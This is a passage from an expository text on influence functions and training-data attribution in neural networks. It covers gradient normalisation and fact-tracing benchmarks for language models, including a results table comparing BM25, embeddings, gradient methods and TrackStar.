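Copies also hide memorisation. If the training set contained ten copies of the unusual example, each would have a self-influence of only 0.05, because training on one copy also lowers the loss on the others. A text that appears many times in a language model's training data can therefore have low self-influence even though the model can reproduce it verbatim.

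### Large gradients and unrelated queries

A dot product is the product of two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so for a given query at one checkpoint, the ranking depends only on each training gradient's length and its cosine with the query gradient. A training gradient of length 50 with a cosine of 0.02 scores 1 per unit length of the query gradient, while one of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9 scores 0.9. The first example ranks higher even though it is almost unrelated to the query. It will also outrank more relevant examples for many other queries, as a proponent when the small cosine is positive and as an opponent when it is negative.

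In language models, the length of the text adds to the problem. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) summed the gradient over all the tokens in a passage and found that plain dot products often returned long, irrelevant passages. Xia and colleagues averaged over tokens in LESS, and short answers got the high scores instead. The direction of the bias depends on whether the loss is summed or averaged.

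The usual remedy is to divide each gradient by its length, which turns the dot product into the cosine. Barshan and colleagues gave a justification for this kind of correction in 2020. They looked for the training example that would change the query's loss most for a limited change in the overall loss. An example that alters every prediction must then affect the query more to rank high. For a static influence function, this means dividing the score by √(gᵀH⁻¹g), where g is the example's gradient and H is the Hessian. If H is the identity matrix, the divisor is the gradient's length.

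For a network with a single output, we can calculate exactly what the cosine discards:

cosine = ± K(x′, x) / √(K(x, x) K(x′, x′))

The sign is positive if the two errors have the same sign. The sizes of the errors cancel, so two of the three reasons for a high score disappear. If every message in the spam example has a kernel of 12 with itself, the near-copy gets a cosine of 0.83 and the lottery scam 0.08, which reverses their order. The cosine is better for finding messages that resemble the query as the model represents them. But the lottery scam lowered the query's loss more, which a ranking by cosine doesn't show.

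The cosine can also hide a harmful training example. If one corrupted document made the model worse at everything, it would have a large effect on every query without especially resembling any of them. It makes sense to look at the gradient lengths separately before dividing by them.

### Tracing facts in language models

Fact tracing is the task of finding the training texts from which a language model learned a fact. It seems like an ideal test, since we can tell by reading whether a text states the fact. Akyürek and colleagues introduced a benchmark for it in 2022 and compared gradient methods with BM25, a word-matching formula that doesn't use the model. BM25 found the relevant texts more reliably.

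Chang and colleagues made the task much harder. Earlier tests had searched about 300 distracting texts per query, while theirs searched whole collections. The difference is large. In their replication, TRAK achieved a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 in the small setting and 0.001 among 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia. (The reciprocal rank is 1 if the first text stating the fact is at the top of the list, ½ if it comes second, and so on.)

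The main model had 8 billion parameters and trained on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages. The queries were 5,415 facts written as sentences to complete, such as the country where Carleton College is located. The proposed method, TrackStar, uses gradients from the final checkpoint. It rescales them with the optimiser's estimates of typical gradient size, compresses them by random projection, and applies an approximate inverse Hessian. It then scores each passage by the cosine similarity between its processed gradient and the query's.

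They scored every method on whether it found passages that state the fact, as judged by another language model, and on whether those passages changed the prediction. To measure the second, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose, averaged over the top ten passages. The table shows the results for C4.

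| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko (text embeddings) | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |

BM25 was best at finding passages that state the fact, while TrackStar was best at finding passages that change the prediction. Better retrieval of passages that state the fact wouldn't remove this difference. In the Wikipedia test, training on sentences that the benchmark lists as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for TrackStar's choices.

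The second measure favours gradient methods, because the first-order formula describes one step from the final checkpoint. The plain dot product did surprisingly badly on this measure, since it should predict the effect of a step better than the cosine, which ignores the size of the gradient. Chang and colleagues conclude that normalisation removes noise. The optimiser may also contribute, since many training set-ups cap the size of an update, and an example with a huge gradient then has less effect than its dot product predicts.

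This measure also can't show which passages taught the model the fact. A passage that taught it early in training may have almost no gradient by the end. This may have happened with the most frequent facts, for which fewer of TrackStar's top results were supporting passages. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learned these facts early, though some of the queries were also badly formed.

For facts that C4 mentions between 100 and 1,000 times, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% didn't but shared at least part of a name with the query. For example, the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a different man called Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed from the name. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage gave only his birthplace,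 Amsterdam. Other results were noise, including a page that repeated "English" dozens of times.

Passages like these can help with debugging. Among 1,592 questions that the model got wrong, 28.5% had a top passage that supported its answer. Many of those answers were correct alternatives, such as "actor" instead of "comedian" for Ricky Gervais. More often, the passages matched only part of a name, which suggests that the model was guessing.

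The gap narrowed with scale, as TrackStar ranked supporting passages higher for larger models and after more training. Chang and colleagues infer that more capable models rely more on texts that state the fact. That is plausible, but better gradients could produce the same trend without any change in how the model learns.

A lack of remaining error also largely explains why most gradient methods missed the planted documents in Yu and colleagues' test with invented facts. So influence and factual support disagree partly because the formula depends on remaining error, and partly because models really do use names and other clues.

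### What a similar gradient leaves open

A large kernel value shows that two examples change the network's outputs through many of the same parameters, in matching directions, but it doesn't show what the examples have in common. Suppose a linear classifier has one feature for the shape of a wolf and one for snow. A training photo and a query that both show a wolf in snow have a kernel value of 2, with 1 from each feature. The same training photo has a kernel value of 1 with a photo of a wolf on grass, and also with a photo of a dog in snow. We can't tell from the value of 2 alone whether the classifier learned about wolves or about snow from the training photo.

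In a real network, the shared element may be something a reader would not think of. Chang and colleagues found that many of the top passages for their queries resembled the wording of the question template rather than the fact being asked about. They reduced this by weakening about 1,000 of the 65,536 numbers in each compressed gradient. In the Azaña example, the link between art and politics came from reading the texts, not from the TracIn scores.

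We can test such an explanation by changing the query. If the wolf photo's score falls when we replace the snow with grass but not when we replace the wolf with a dog, the two gradients probably have snow in common. Splitting the dot product by layer or by token can further narrow down what they share. To find out whether the classifier learned to rely on snow from that photo, however, we would have to remove the snow from the photo, retrain, and see whether the prediction changes.
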